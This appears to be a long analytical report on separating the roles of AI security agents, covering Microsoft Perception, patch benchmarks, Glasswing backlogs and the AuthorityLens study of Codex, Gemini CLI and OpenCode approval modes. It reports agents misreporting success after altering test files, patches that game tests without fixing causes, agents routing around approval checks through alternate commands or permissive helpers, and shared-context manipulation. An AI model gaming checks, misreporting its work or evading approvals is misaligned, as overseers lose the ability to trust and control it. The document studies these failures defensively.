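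When an attack is in progress, slow approval of containment measures can be nearly as bad as no defence. A company could keep someone on call to approve them or let an agent isolate machines without approval.

The argument is weaker for permanent repairs. Once the firewall blocks the dangerous requests, the shop's owner can take a day to review the new access rule. Microsoft's plan, as Montenegro reports it, similarly automates reversible actions first. Reversible actions can still be costly, though. If an agent wrongly isolates the shop's payment server, someone can reconnect it, but the shop loses every sale in the meantime.

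### Fewer handoffs and a chance to refuse

Microsoft promises on its product page that findings move straight to a fix, with "fewer handoffs and less repeated analysis". Separation of duties requires at least one handoff, because the person or agent receiving the work must have a chance to refuse it.

Some handoffs offer no protection. If an analyst copies a finding from one program into another so that a different team can see it, automating the copying loses nothing. A fixer's request for approval is valuable because the approver might refuse. Microsoft could remove much of the copying and still keep the approval, and it promises on the same product page that Perception asks before critical actions.

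The promise of less repeated analysis is harder to reconcile with separating the roles. The request for bank statements that exposed Crundwell might have looked redundant to someone interested only in efficiency. Likewise, a defender that accepts the finder's conclusion saves time, but it also accepts any mistake it would have discovered by sending the finder's request to the shop again.

Shared context involves the same trade-off. Microsoft argues that a common map makes the agents' reasoning more accurate and consistent, and spares each agent from piecing together the same information. These advantages depend on the map being right. If it wrongly labels the shop's customer table as a public list of products, the red agent may see no reason to report that strangers can read it. If it does report the problem, a green agent may rank it last, and the approver may agree after reading the same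 label. The table would then stay open even though the agents and the approver had all stayed within their permissions.

Montenegro warns that the map's usefulness depends on its coverage, and that intrusions tend to start where it has gaps, such as systems the IT department doesn't know about and out-of-date inventories. An attacker who can write to the shared context might also steer several agents at once.

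The shop could have its agents share the finding and the evidence, rather than everything or nothing, and have the defender check the most important facts at their source. The defender could repeat the finder's request and look at the first few rows of the table to see whether they contain products or people's addresses. Each check takes seconds, and together they would catch the mistake in the map.

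### Documented controls and published results

Microsoft has documented many of the controls a customer would need to divide authority. United Nations University found that agents have assigned identities and permissions, with role-based rules for who can deploy, configure and interact with them. Microsoft's product page also lists least-privilege access and a log of every agent action.

The company has also introduced controls that monitor the agents themselves. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes features that assess each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, shut it down or require a person to intervene. Spcnet.it lists a related feature, Dynamic Agent Risk, as still in preview in November. It also covers agents from other companies, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

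But a customer can have all these controls without separating duties. If one administrator both configures the Risk Reduction Agent and approves its requests, that person could give the agent wider permissions, tell it to make a harmful change and then approve the change. The log would record each step, but nobody else could have refused the change. United Nations University therefore asks whether organisations can enforce separation of duties in Perception and scope permissions narrowly enough for different parts of a business. It also asks what happens when a recommendation is wrong and how a customer can undo it.

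A few days after the preview opened in August, United Nations University noted that Microsoft had not yet published a record of how the controls behave when an agent is wrong or manipulated. It advised customers to test approvals during realistic incidents, when staff are under pressure, and to practise undoing changes.

Forrester worries more about how the agents affect one another. Agents can respond differently to the same situation, and in a connected system one agent's failure can spread to the others. Forrester recommends giving each agent separate permissions, preventing irreversible actions and recording enough information to trace a failure. It has heard good reports from users of Microsoft's earlier agents, such as one that triages phishing emails, but considers Perception much more complex.

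The published results mostly concern how much work the agents can do:

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The triage agent can handle about 80% of alerts in a typical Defender queue | How many alerts the agent covers |
| The Web App Pen Test Agent solved 31.0% of tasks on a benchmark called Incalmo, against 15.2% for OpenAI's Codex | The finder's skill |
| The same agent stayed within its permitted boundaries in 91% of constrained tests | How often the finder respects limits |
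| MDASH scored 96% on a benchmark called CyberGym | How often MDASH finds an input that crashes vulnerable code |

The 80% figure comes from Microsoft's analysis of about eight million alerts, and Tadros (2026) notes in *Microsoft Perception* that coverage varies between organisations. The figure measures how many alerts the agent reaches a verdict on, not how many of those verdicts are right. If the shop gets 1,000 alerts a day, the agent would reach a verdict on about 800. If it wrongly dismissed just 1% of those, it would miss eight real threats a day.

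The CyberGym score and the cost savings Microsoft reports with it apply to a different product, MDASH, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview*. Finding a crash in a program also requires different skills from choosing a safe repair for a live shop.

The 91% figure matters most for dividing authority because it measures how often an agent keeps to its assigned limits. The Web App Pen Test Agent broke its limits in 9% of the constrained tests. If the same rate applied independently to each test of the shop, the chance of at least one breach in ten tests would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Spcnet.it cautions that the benchmark figures come from a laboratory and don't guarantee the same results on a particular customer's systems, where the rate could be higher or lower. Some breaches may also be trivial. Still, an owner who relied on the agent to obey its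 limits would be taking a large risk, and would do better to make the forbidden actions impossible.

None of the four results measures how often an approver stops a bad change. A customer could test this by slipping twenty faulty firewall rules among the agent's genuine proposals and counting how many the staff approve.

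## What dividing the work does for the quality of fixes

Dividing the work among a finder, a defender and a fixer could produce better fixes even if all three share one credential, because each agent can have instructions and tools suited to its job, and one agent may notice another's mistakes. Economists have studied whether two opposed investigators gather evidence better than one neutral investigator, though only part of their argument applies to AI agents.

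### One investigator or two advocates

Courts hear opposing lawyers, although one impartial investigator could in principle look for evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a single investigator may search badly when their pay depends on the decision.

Suppose the shop's owner hires people to advise on the access rule. Evidence that the rule exposes customers' data would favor tightening it, and evidence that it blocks staff from orders they need would favor loosening it. The owner changes the rule accordingly if evidence turns up on only one side, and leaves it alone if evidence turns up on both sides or neither. Investigating one side costs K and finds evidence with probability x. The owner can't see how hard anyone searched, so pay can depend only on the decision.

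A single investigator must earn more when the rule changes, or they could do nothing and collect the same pay. But once they have found evidence for tightening the rule, they have a reason not to look for opposing evidence, because it would cancel the first finding and they would lose the reward.

In a simplified version of the model, the investigator chooses in advance which sides to search, and earns w if the rule changes. Searching one side succeeds with probability x. Searching both succeeds with probability 2x(1 − x), because exactly one search must find something. The second search is therefore worth its cost only if

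w · x(1 − 2x) ≥ K

If x is 0.3 and K is $100, w must be at least $833. The investigator then earns $350 on average for work that costs $200. If x is 0.5 or more, no reward is large enough.

Now suppose the owner hires two advocates, one to search each side, and rewards each only if the decision goes their way. An advocate wins with probability x(1 − x), so a reward of K/(x(1 − x)), or $476, is enough. Each advocate earns $100 on average, so the owner gets both searches for an average of $200.

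This advantage depends on the owner paying for decisions instead of evidence. If the owner could check the evidence and pay $333 for each sound piece, one investigator would search for evidence on both sides for the same $200. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that pay for information and concludes that agents who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones.

In the shop, the finder would argue that a weakness is real, and the defender would look for signs of a false alarm. But the defender also decides each case, unlike an advocate, who presents evidence for someone else to judge. The owner could instead have the defender present its best evidence against each finding, and send disputed cases to a person to decide.

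The analogy is also weaker because the agents receive no pay. The owner can instruct one agent to search both sides and can set a budget for each.

Even unpaid agents can stop searching too early. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, gave 19 vulnerabilities to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. It reported success on all 19, but in three cases the patched program failed its tests or the agent had modified the test files. Training that rewards finished tasks might encourage agents to stop early. A second agent told only to break the patch has no patch of its own to defend.

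### Testing somebody else's patch

Automated repair usually runs as a loop. The finder supplies a proof of vulnerability (an input that makes the program crash or misbehave). Another component runs it to confirm the problem, and the fixer writes a patch. A tester then rebuilds the program, reruns the proof and runs the project's usual tests. If anything fails, the results go back to the fixer for another attempt.

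A patch can pass these tests without repairing anything. Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, gives the example of wrapping a Java program's entry point in code that catches every error, so that the crash no longer shows. While developing AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for automated repair, Meta (2025) saw some models remove or alter code to prevent the crash without fixing its cause.

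The shop's fixer could do the same by blocking the exact request in the finder's report and then testing only that request. A separate tester could try other order numbers, log in as a different customer, and check that real customers can still see their own orders.

AutoPatchBench adds two stricter tests for patches that pass the first check. Fuzzing runs the patched program on many varied inputs to look for crashes that the original proof misses. Differential testing compares the patched program's behaviour with that of a version containing a verified human fix. Differential testing is powerful but requires an existing fix, so it suits a benchmark better than a team fixing new vulnerabilities.

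Testers make mistakes too. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) compares five models and reports that five of the security tests rejected valid fixes that took an unexpected approach. Correcting the tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 percentage points.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of automated finding and fixing is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted most of the vulnerabilities by hand in real open-source programs.

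The systems together found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 (68% of the total and 80% of those found), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

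DARPA's figure of $152 per task covers more than patches. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking such items. The teams spent a total of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted vulnerability that at least one of them patched. The $8,300 figure overstates the cost of using one system, because seven teams duplicated each other's work. Team Atlanta, which won, spent about $103,000 and produced 31 correct patches, or roughly $3,300 per patch, including the cost of finding the vulnerabilities.

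The leading teams divided the patching very differently. The table lists the top five in order of final score, with the number of patches the organisers counted for each after removing duplicates.

| Team | How it organised patching | Patches counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Eight patching agents of different designs | 37 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | Four agents, for diagnosis, strategy, writing and reflection | 24 | 79% |
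| Theori | A patch-writing agent that consults another about the code | 63 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | One agent design with 23 strategies | 60 | 23% |
| Shellphish | Agents for triage, programming and criticism, plus a simpler patcher | 11 | 100% |

The number of agents doesn't explain these results. Theori, which divided the work, and Fuzzing Brain, which didn't, both had low accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. The more accurate systems tended to test patches against several proofs, fuzz the patched program, or have a model criticise the patch. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and got all 11 patches right, though it may also have submitted only its safest patches.

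Overall scores depended even more on reliability. One challenge, based on the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and may have crashed two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues did not remove components one at a time to measure what each contributed, so we can't tell from the competition how much any team gained from dividing the work.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

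*PatchIsland* (2026) distinguishes plausible patches, which stop the crash and pass the tests, from correct ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often plausible patches were wrong by testing two simpler systems, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval (one of Team Atlanta's eight agents), on the competition's vulnerabilities. Both systems received a working proof for each vulnerability. Experts then read every patch that had passed the automatic checks and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) to be wrong.

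Some patches stopped an infinite loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without correcting the mistake that caused it. One altered the colours at the edges of images. Another removed an instruction that freed memory, so the program would gradually use more and more memory.

In the competition, 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits's were wrong. Their extra checks probably account for some of the improvement, but the comparison isn't exact because the teams used different models and chose which patches to submit.

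Checking the patches also cost more than generating them. MultiRetrieval's patches cost $222 in model fees, while reviewing them took a person-week, or about 40 minutes per patch assuming a 40-hour week.

Adding more patch writers doesn't remove the need for a good tester. Suppose an agent writes a correct patch half the time, and every correct patch and 40% of wrong ones pass the tests. Out of 100 attempts, 50 correct patches and 20 wrong ones pass, so 71% of accepted patches are correct. If the owner adds similar agents and takes the first accepted patch, the system will produce a patch more often, but 29% of its patches will still be wrong. A tester that accepts only 10% of wrong patches raises the correct share to 91%.

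Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* gives a practical reason for using several patch-writing agents anyway. A single agent became complex and brittle as the team extended it to more kinds of vulnerability, but the team could build and maintain specialised agents separately.

### Comparing one agent with several

Xu and colleagues compared designs more directly, using 19 Java vulnerabilities from the competition. A fixed workflow followed the same steps every time, a single agent chose its own steps, and a multi-agent system had separate agents for code gathering, diagnosis, strategy, patch writing, validation and reflection.

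| Design | Fixed with GPT-5 | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Several specialised agents | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 |

With specialised agents, GPT-5 produced one more fix and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five fewer. The experiment covered only 19 vulnerabilities, so GPT-5's gain could easily be chance, and there is little reason here to expect specialised agents to write better patches in general.

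The designs did not have equal computing budgets. Equal budgets would probably not have helped the specialised agents, because they had substantially higher overhead than the single agent. Claude Code used more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the purpose-built systems, which may partly explain its lead.

The specialised agents did better on one bug in a program called ZooKeeper. The program counted the colons in a server's address but started each search from the beginning, so it could find the same colon forever. Claude Code made a change, decided it was enough and stopped before running all the proofs. The specialised agents running on GPT-5 fixed the problem by making each search start after the previous colon. A single agent required to run every proof before finishing might have caught the problem too.

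The experiment also didn't test an independent checker. Most of its specialised agents read and extended the same message history, so the validating agent could see the writer's reasoning and might accept it too readily.

*Prism* (2026), which describes several teams of agents working on repairs, reports a more favourable result. The system fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities (84%) from the AI Cyber Challenge, beating other systems by 27 to 70 percentage points. It fixed 13 of 21 cases where the crash report didn't point to the place that needed fixing. Prism also introduced a new way of searching the code, so its lead can't be attributed to dividing the work alone.

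Better models have narrowed the gap between simple and elaborate systems. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the earlier test on the same 63 vulnerabilities. The best coding agents fixed about 45, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the original study. About 80% of their plausible patches were correct, roughly the same as for the competition's two highest-scoring systems. The team ran each configuration only once, and newer models' training data may include the published competition material.

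Results are much worse for harder vulnerabilities. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex, recently disclosed vulnerabilities (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). Only 26% of 6,080 patches succeeded, meaning that they closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour.

In the same study, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, models succeeded 31% of the time when they received carefully checked information and 15% when the information about the cause or the right repair was wrong. A finder that misdiagnoses a weakness can therefore roughly halve the fixer's chance of success, which gives the defender another reason to test the diagnosis before passing it on.

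### Findings waiting for a fix

When finding and fixing are separate jobs, one can far outpace the other. Suppose the shop's finder produces ten confirmed findings a day and the fixer can complete four. After 30 days, 180 findings are waiting to be fixed. Doubling the finder's speed would raise that to 480, while doubling the fixer's speed would cut it to 60.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a large-scale example. Since April 2026, the company and its partners have used Anthropic's models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic reports many of the findings to open-source maintainers, who often have to write the fixes. A public ledger tracks these reports.

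*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of the November ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. The ledger listed 217 of 37,966 candidate findings (0.6%) as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not listed as fixed.

The 217 figure makes the repair effort look slower than it is. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 vulnerabilities with a released fix, whether or not the maintainers replied to the report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Garrity used the narrower status in the ledger. The choice of count greatly changes the apparent trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 more fixes between September and November, but Anthropic's wider count rose by 208 from the 421 noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts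 Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

Most of the 37,966 candidates never reached anyone who could fix them, so the number reported is a fairer baseline. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the same counts in May, which allows a consistent comparison.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
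| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch roughly tripled. Some problems were reported too recently to leave much time for a fix, and others may turn out not to need one. The figures also exclude repairs that Glasswing's partners make to their own products.

Deciding which findings are real takes much of the human effort. Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 candidates but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Poireault reports that it had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which clears Anthropic's queue by making the maintainers do the defender's job.

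Maintainers often disagree with the finder. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. It rejected 19 and confirmed six as low severity. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total and counted as valid both duplicates and bugs that maintainers might decline to fix.

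Sending a patch with each finding would help maintainers write fixes. Google now offers this for some open-source projects. It tests each patch in isolation and, during the beta phase, has its own engineers review it. Somebody still has to decide whether the patch is correct, and the maintainer may know things about the program that Google's engineers don't.

Checking findings before reporting them also helps. Cornelißen's much smaller AI-assisted search reported 120 findings in 15 projects, with a reproducible demonstration for each finding. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The projects and findings may have been easier than Glasswing's, but a modest number of well-supported reports is easier to handle than thousands of unverified ones. The shop's owner could apply the same idea by capping the queue, so that once twenty confirmed findings are waiting, the finder stops looking for new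 weaknesses and retests the fixer's repairs instead.

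## How to tell whether authority is really divided

The first premise in the argument for separating roles is that serious harm requires more than one of them. A list of roles can't establish this, because an agent may be able to do things outside its role. For example, the shop's owner may believe that only the fixer and the defender together can change the access rule, while the finder still has an old administrator password that nobody cancelled. To test the premise, the owner has to work out which agents could cause each kind of harm by any route the system leaves open.

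AuthorityLens, a framework published in September 2026, calculates whether authority is really divided. It starts from results, such as a deleted file or a deployed change, and ignores job titles.

### Outcomes, principals and coalitions

The owner lists outcomes, then finds every group of principals that could bring about each one. An agent that carries out the operation belongs to the group. A reviewer belongs if the operation can't go ahead without its fresh approval. An agent that only assigned the task doesn't belong, and neither does ordinary software that applies fixed rules, because it makes no decisions.

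The groups that matter are the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups that can carry out an action together but couldn't if any member left. For example, the finder, the fixer and the defender could deploy a change together, but the finder isn't needed, so the minimal coalition is the fixer and the defender.

Suppose the shop's owner lists four outcomes:

| Outcome | Minimal sufficient coalition | Size |
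|---|---|---|
| Test an exploit | Finder | 1 |
| Close an incident | Defender | 1 |
| Deploy a change | Fixer and defender | 2 |
| Delete the backups | None | None |

AuthorityLens has three scores. System Authority is the share of outcomes that some group can bring about:

System Authority = possible outcomes / all outcomes = 3/4

Authority Separation is the average number of principals an outcome requires. If m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x, the owner averages m(x) over the possible outcomes, leaving out the backups:

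Authority Separation = (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 4/3

A score of 1 would mean that one principal could bring about every possible outcome alone. Li and colleagues' k-person rule sets a minimum for m(x) in advance, while AuthorityLens measures the actual value of m(x).

Principal Authority measures how much one principal can do. Let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition for x that includes principal p. The principal gets 1/d(p, x) for that outcome, or zero if no such coalition includes it. The score is the average over all N outcomes, including impossible ones:

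Principal Authority of p = (1/N) × Σ 1/d(p, x)

For the shop, this gives:

- Finder: (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25
- Defender: (0 + 1 + 1/2 + 0) / 4 = 0.375
- Fixer: (0 + 0 + 1/2 + 0) / 4 = 0.125

The fixer scores lowest even though it writes every change, because it can do nothing on the list alone.

### An orchestrator with everyone's keys

The orchestrator's score is zero because it has only passed messages so far. But an orchestrator that starts the other agents may also store their credentials. If it can use those credentials, it can test an exploit as the finder, close an incident as the defender, and both propose and approve a change.

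| Score | Orchestrator passes messages | Orchestrator can use every key |
|---|---|---|
| System Authority | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Authority Separation | 1.33 | 1 |
| Finder | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Defender | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Fixer | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Orchestrator | 0 | 0.75 |

Authority Separation falls to 1, the lowest possible value for this team, although the finder, defender and fixer have the same jobs and permissions as before. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can deploy a change without the fixer or the defender, even though the fixer still needs the defender to deploy one.

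The agents' scores now add up to 1.5, twice the System Authority, because Principal Authority is not a share of a fixed total. The Shapley value, a more familiar measure from game theory, does divide a fixed total. The orchestrator, fixer and defender can join a group in six different orders, and an agent's Shapley value for deploying a change is the fraction of those orders in which its arrival makes the deployment possible. The orchestrator gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. Without the orchestrator's new powers, the fixer and the defender would get 1/2 each.

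The fixer's Shapley value therefore falls when the orchestrator gains the fixer's keys. Reading this as a loss of power would be misleading here, since the fixer can still do exactly what it could before, and its AuthorityLens score does not change.

AuthorityLens also scores each principal on its best opportunity, however rare. If the defender is offline at weekends and the database then accepts changes without approval, the fixer can deploy alone on Saturday. The fixer's score for deployment rises from 1/2 to 1, and the outcome's m(x) falls to 1, even though the rule works on weekdays. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, because an attacker can wait until the defender is offline.

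### Measuring three coding agents

The researchers applied their method to three coding agents, Codex (from OpenAI), Gemini CLI (from Google) and OpenCode. A fixer is often a coding agent of this kind, and all three can add reviewers or helper agents, though none of them is a red, blue and green team.

The test list contained 599 outcomes, from reading a file to changing access rights and deploying software. Each outcome required a real result. To replace a credential, for example, an agent had to activate the new one and retire the old one. The researchers studied the source code of fixed versions of each product and carried out the operations in simulated environments with fake data. They then looked for the smallest coalition for each outcome in each of 13 configurations, a total of 7,787 cases.

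The configurations differ mainly in when the agent needs permission. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex: a sandbox that limits what commands can reach, and an approval policy that determines when the agent must ask. Requests to go beyond the sandbox are approved by a person in Ask mode and by a reviewer agent in Auto mode. Full Access removes both layers, which OpenAI doesn't recommend.

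Gemini's Default mode asks the user before running most commands, Auto-edit relaxes this for file edits, and Yolo runs ordinary commands without asking. Each mode can be combined with Model Review, in which a second model checks the agent's requests.

| Configuration | One principal suffices | Two needed | Three needed | Impossible | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask or Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
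| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini Default with Model Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.69 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with Model Review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.67 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
| Gemini Yolo with Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
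| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |
| Gemini Plan with Model Review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.95 |

Even in Ask mode, Codex can bring about 318 of the outcomes (53%) without anyone's approval. Many of these are ordinary work, such as editing a project's files, so the figure isn't alarming in itself. But an organisation can't assume that an approval setting covers the outcomes it cares about.

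With Full Access, 279 outcomes no longer need a second party, and the agent's own score rises from 0.764 to 1. Someone who compared only what Codex can do in the two modes would miss this change, because Full Access makes only two more outcomes possible and System Authority barely rises, from 0.997 to 1.

### Two modes called Plan

OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a Plan mode for working out a change before making it. According to OpenCode's *Agents*, Plan explores and plans without editing normal project files, while Build is the default coding agent. Researchers nevertheless found that a single agent could produce the same 537 outcomes in either mode.

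Plan blocks OpenCode's file-editing tool but leaves the agent a shell for running commands, many of which can change files. The agent can also hand work to a helper that has Build's editing tool. According to OpenCode's version 2 documentation, Plan does not generally deny shell commands. A user who switches to Plan as a precaution may get less protection than the name suggests.

Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a read-only mode with a limited set of tools, and the measurements broadly support this. Plan mode removes the shell entirely, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76, most of which involve reading.

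The same difference could arise in the shop if the owner removes the fixer's tool for editing access rules but leaves it a database console, because the fixer can make the same change there. Removing a tool only helps if the fixer has no other way to make the change.

Gemini's Plan mode also shows that Authority Separation alone is not enough to choose between configurations. Plan's score of 1.09 makes it look less safe than Default mode, which scores 1.86, but a single principal can bring about fewer outcomes in Plan (69) than in Default (79). The score is an average, and it falls because Plan eliminates hundreds of outcomes that needed two principals. Likewise, if the shop's owner banned all deployments, the shop would be harder to damage, with System Authority falling from 3/4 to 1/2, even though Authority Separation would drop from 4/3 to 1.

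### Adding a reviewer

Gemini's Model Review comes closer to real separation of duties. In Yolo mode, turning it on cuts the number of outcomes one principal can bring about alone from 545 to 11. Gemini completes those 11 while validating a request, before the reviewer sees it. The main agent's score falls from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer gets 0.450. All 552 outcomes remain possible, but nearly all now depend on two principals.

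In Default mode, where the user already approves most commands, the reviewer becomes a third necessary party for 473 outcomes. This separates authority in the strict sense, because the reviewer can refuse the work but can't do it.

OpenAI made Codex's reviewer a separate agent because the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the user's task, which may lead it to treat a required approval as an obstacle (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should go ahead.

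But this reviewer can also run commands to investigate before deciding. Although it has read-only access to files, AuthorityLens found 134 outcomes that it could bring about without the main agent. Of these, 104 were reads, 27 changed something other than an ordinary file, and three involved login records or required administrator rights. In one of the 27, the reviewer cancelled uncommitted database changes through a connection that was already open.

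Ask and Auto modes have the same Authority Separation, but Auto adds a principal, the reviewer, with some power of its own. The reviewer scores 0.457, while the user, who does the same approving in Ask mode, scores 0.233.

The shop's defender could have this problem too. If it reads the access log through a database connection that also accepts changes, making its files read-only won't stop it from altering orders. The owner has to restrict the connection as well.

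### Helpers that copy authority

An agent can often start helpers to work on parts of a task. Starting helpers often replicates the agent's authority rather than dividing it, though it may look like a division.

OpenAI's *Subagents* states that Codex's helpers inherit the current sandbox policy. The researchers found that a helper has the same Principal Authority as its parent, which is 0.764 in Ask and Auto modes and 1 in Full Access. If an agent in Ask mode starts five helpers, six agents can each bring about 318 outcomes alone, and Authority Separation stays at 1.47.

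Replication gives an attacker more agents to try, though it doesn't increase the most damage any one agent can do. If each of six agents has an independent 1% chance of being hijacked during a job, the chance that at least one is hijacked is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%.

The owner can give a custom Codex helper a narrower sandbox, such as read-only access, but permissions that a user chooses during a session override the helper's defaults. Suppose the shop's owner sets up a read-only finder as a helper, then later switches the session to Full Access for an urgent repair. The next finder that Codex starts would also get Full Access, even though it is still described as a read-only explorer.

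According to OpenCode, its helpers use their own configured permissions instead of a restricted copy of their parent agent's, so a helper can have permissions that its parent lacks. In the version the researchers studied, the main agent needed the user's approval to open a file of secret settings with the reading tool, but a helper called Explore didn't. By delegating the job to Explore, the main agent could reduce the number of principals needed to open the file from two to one.

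Explore's role is to search and read code, but it could cause all 537 possible outcomes on its own because it had a shell. This may no longer be true, since the version 2 documentation lists only reading and searching tools for Explore.

Gemini CLI shows that helpers don't need all of the main agent's permissions. Its Generalist helper matches the main agent in every mode with a shell, but its Investigator can bring about only 69 outcomes, all reads, and its Help agent none. The Investigator is the best of the three to copy for a finder, though a finder that tests live websites would need some permissions beyond reading.

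### Routes around a check

Some approval checks cover a particular request but not every way of getting the same result. Researchers examined eight deletion outcomes in Codex, five inside the agent's workspace and three outside it. Codex in Ask mode detected a direct request to delete and sent it to the user for approval, but an agent could make the same deletion by another route that the check did not cover.

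The agent therefore did not need the user's approval for the five outcomes inside the workspace. It still needed approval for the three outside, because the sandbox blocked the deletion whichever route the agent took. In OpenCode, which had no sandbox around its shell commands, the researchers found 12 outcomes that appeared to need the user's approval but that one agent could bring about alone. They reported the findings privately to OpenAI and OpenCode in September 2026.

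Sometimes an agent can act without a second party for more innocent reasons. Codex asked for approval to install a local software package because the usual method wrote to a temporary store outside the workspace. With another method that avoided the store, the agent could finish the installation alone. The need for approval had depended on how one tool worked, so it offered no lasting protection against the installation itself.

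An owner who counts approval prompts can easily overestimate how separate the roles are. AuthorityLens avoids this mistake in principle by considering every permitted route, but in practice the researchers can only count the routes they find.

Missing a route can make a possible outcome look impossible, or make it seem to need more principals than it does, but never fewer. The measured m(x) is therefore an upper bound, and the measured System Authority is a lower bound. Measured Principal Authority can be too high or too low. If the shop's fixer can in fact deploy changes alone, its score rises from 0.125 to 0.25, while the defender's falls from 0.375 to 0.25 because its approval is no longer needed.

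### Choosing outcomes that matter

The study gives all 599 outcomes equal weight, although some are far more dangerous than others. Reversing the characters in a line of text counts as much as replacing a credential. The scores therefore don't measure expected damage, and a configuration could have high Authority Separation while leaving the worst outcomes to a single agent.

An owner can instead assign each action a weight. Suppose the shop's owner gives testing an exploit a weight of 0.05, closing an incident 0.15, deploying a change 0.5 and deleting the backups 0.3. The finder's Principal Authority falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and the fixer's rises from 0.125 to 0.25. The fixer now looks more powerful than the finder, which seems right if a bad deployment is much worse than an unnecessary test, but the weights are still the owner's guesses.

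The first premise depends more on the individual values of m(x) than on their averages. It holds if, for every outcome x that would seriously harm the shop, either m(x) is at least 2 or no group can bring x about. The four-outcome shop fails this test because the defender can close an incident alone and so cause one of the serious harms, a weakness that stays open while the owner believes it has been closed.

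The owner could fix this by requiring the finder to repeat its test before an incident closes. The defender and the finder would then form a coalition of two, and Authority Separation would rise to (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or 5/3. The defender's score would fall to 0.25 and the finder's would rise to 0.375. But the list would still omit serious outcomes, such as copying the customer table elsewhere. If the finder can do that alone, the premise still fails, and no score based on the four listed outcomes would show this.

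### Reviewers who approve almost anything

AuthorityLens measures what a group could do, without estimating how likely it is to do it. In the study, the researchers supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves. This is the right way to test whether an approval is necessary, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer would ever refuse.

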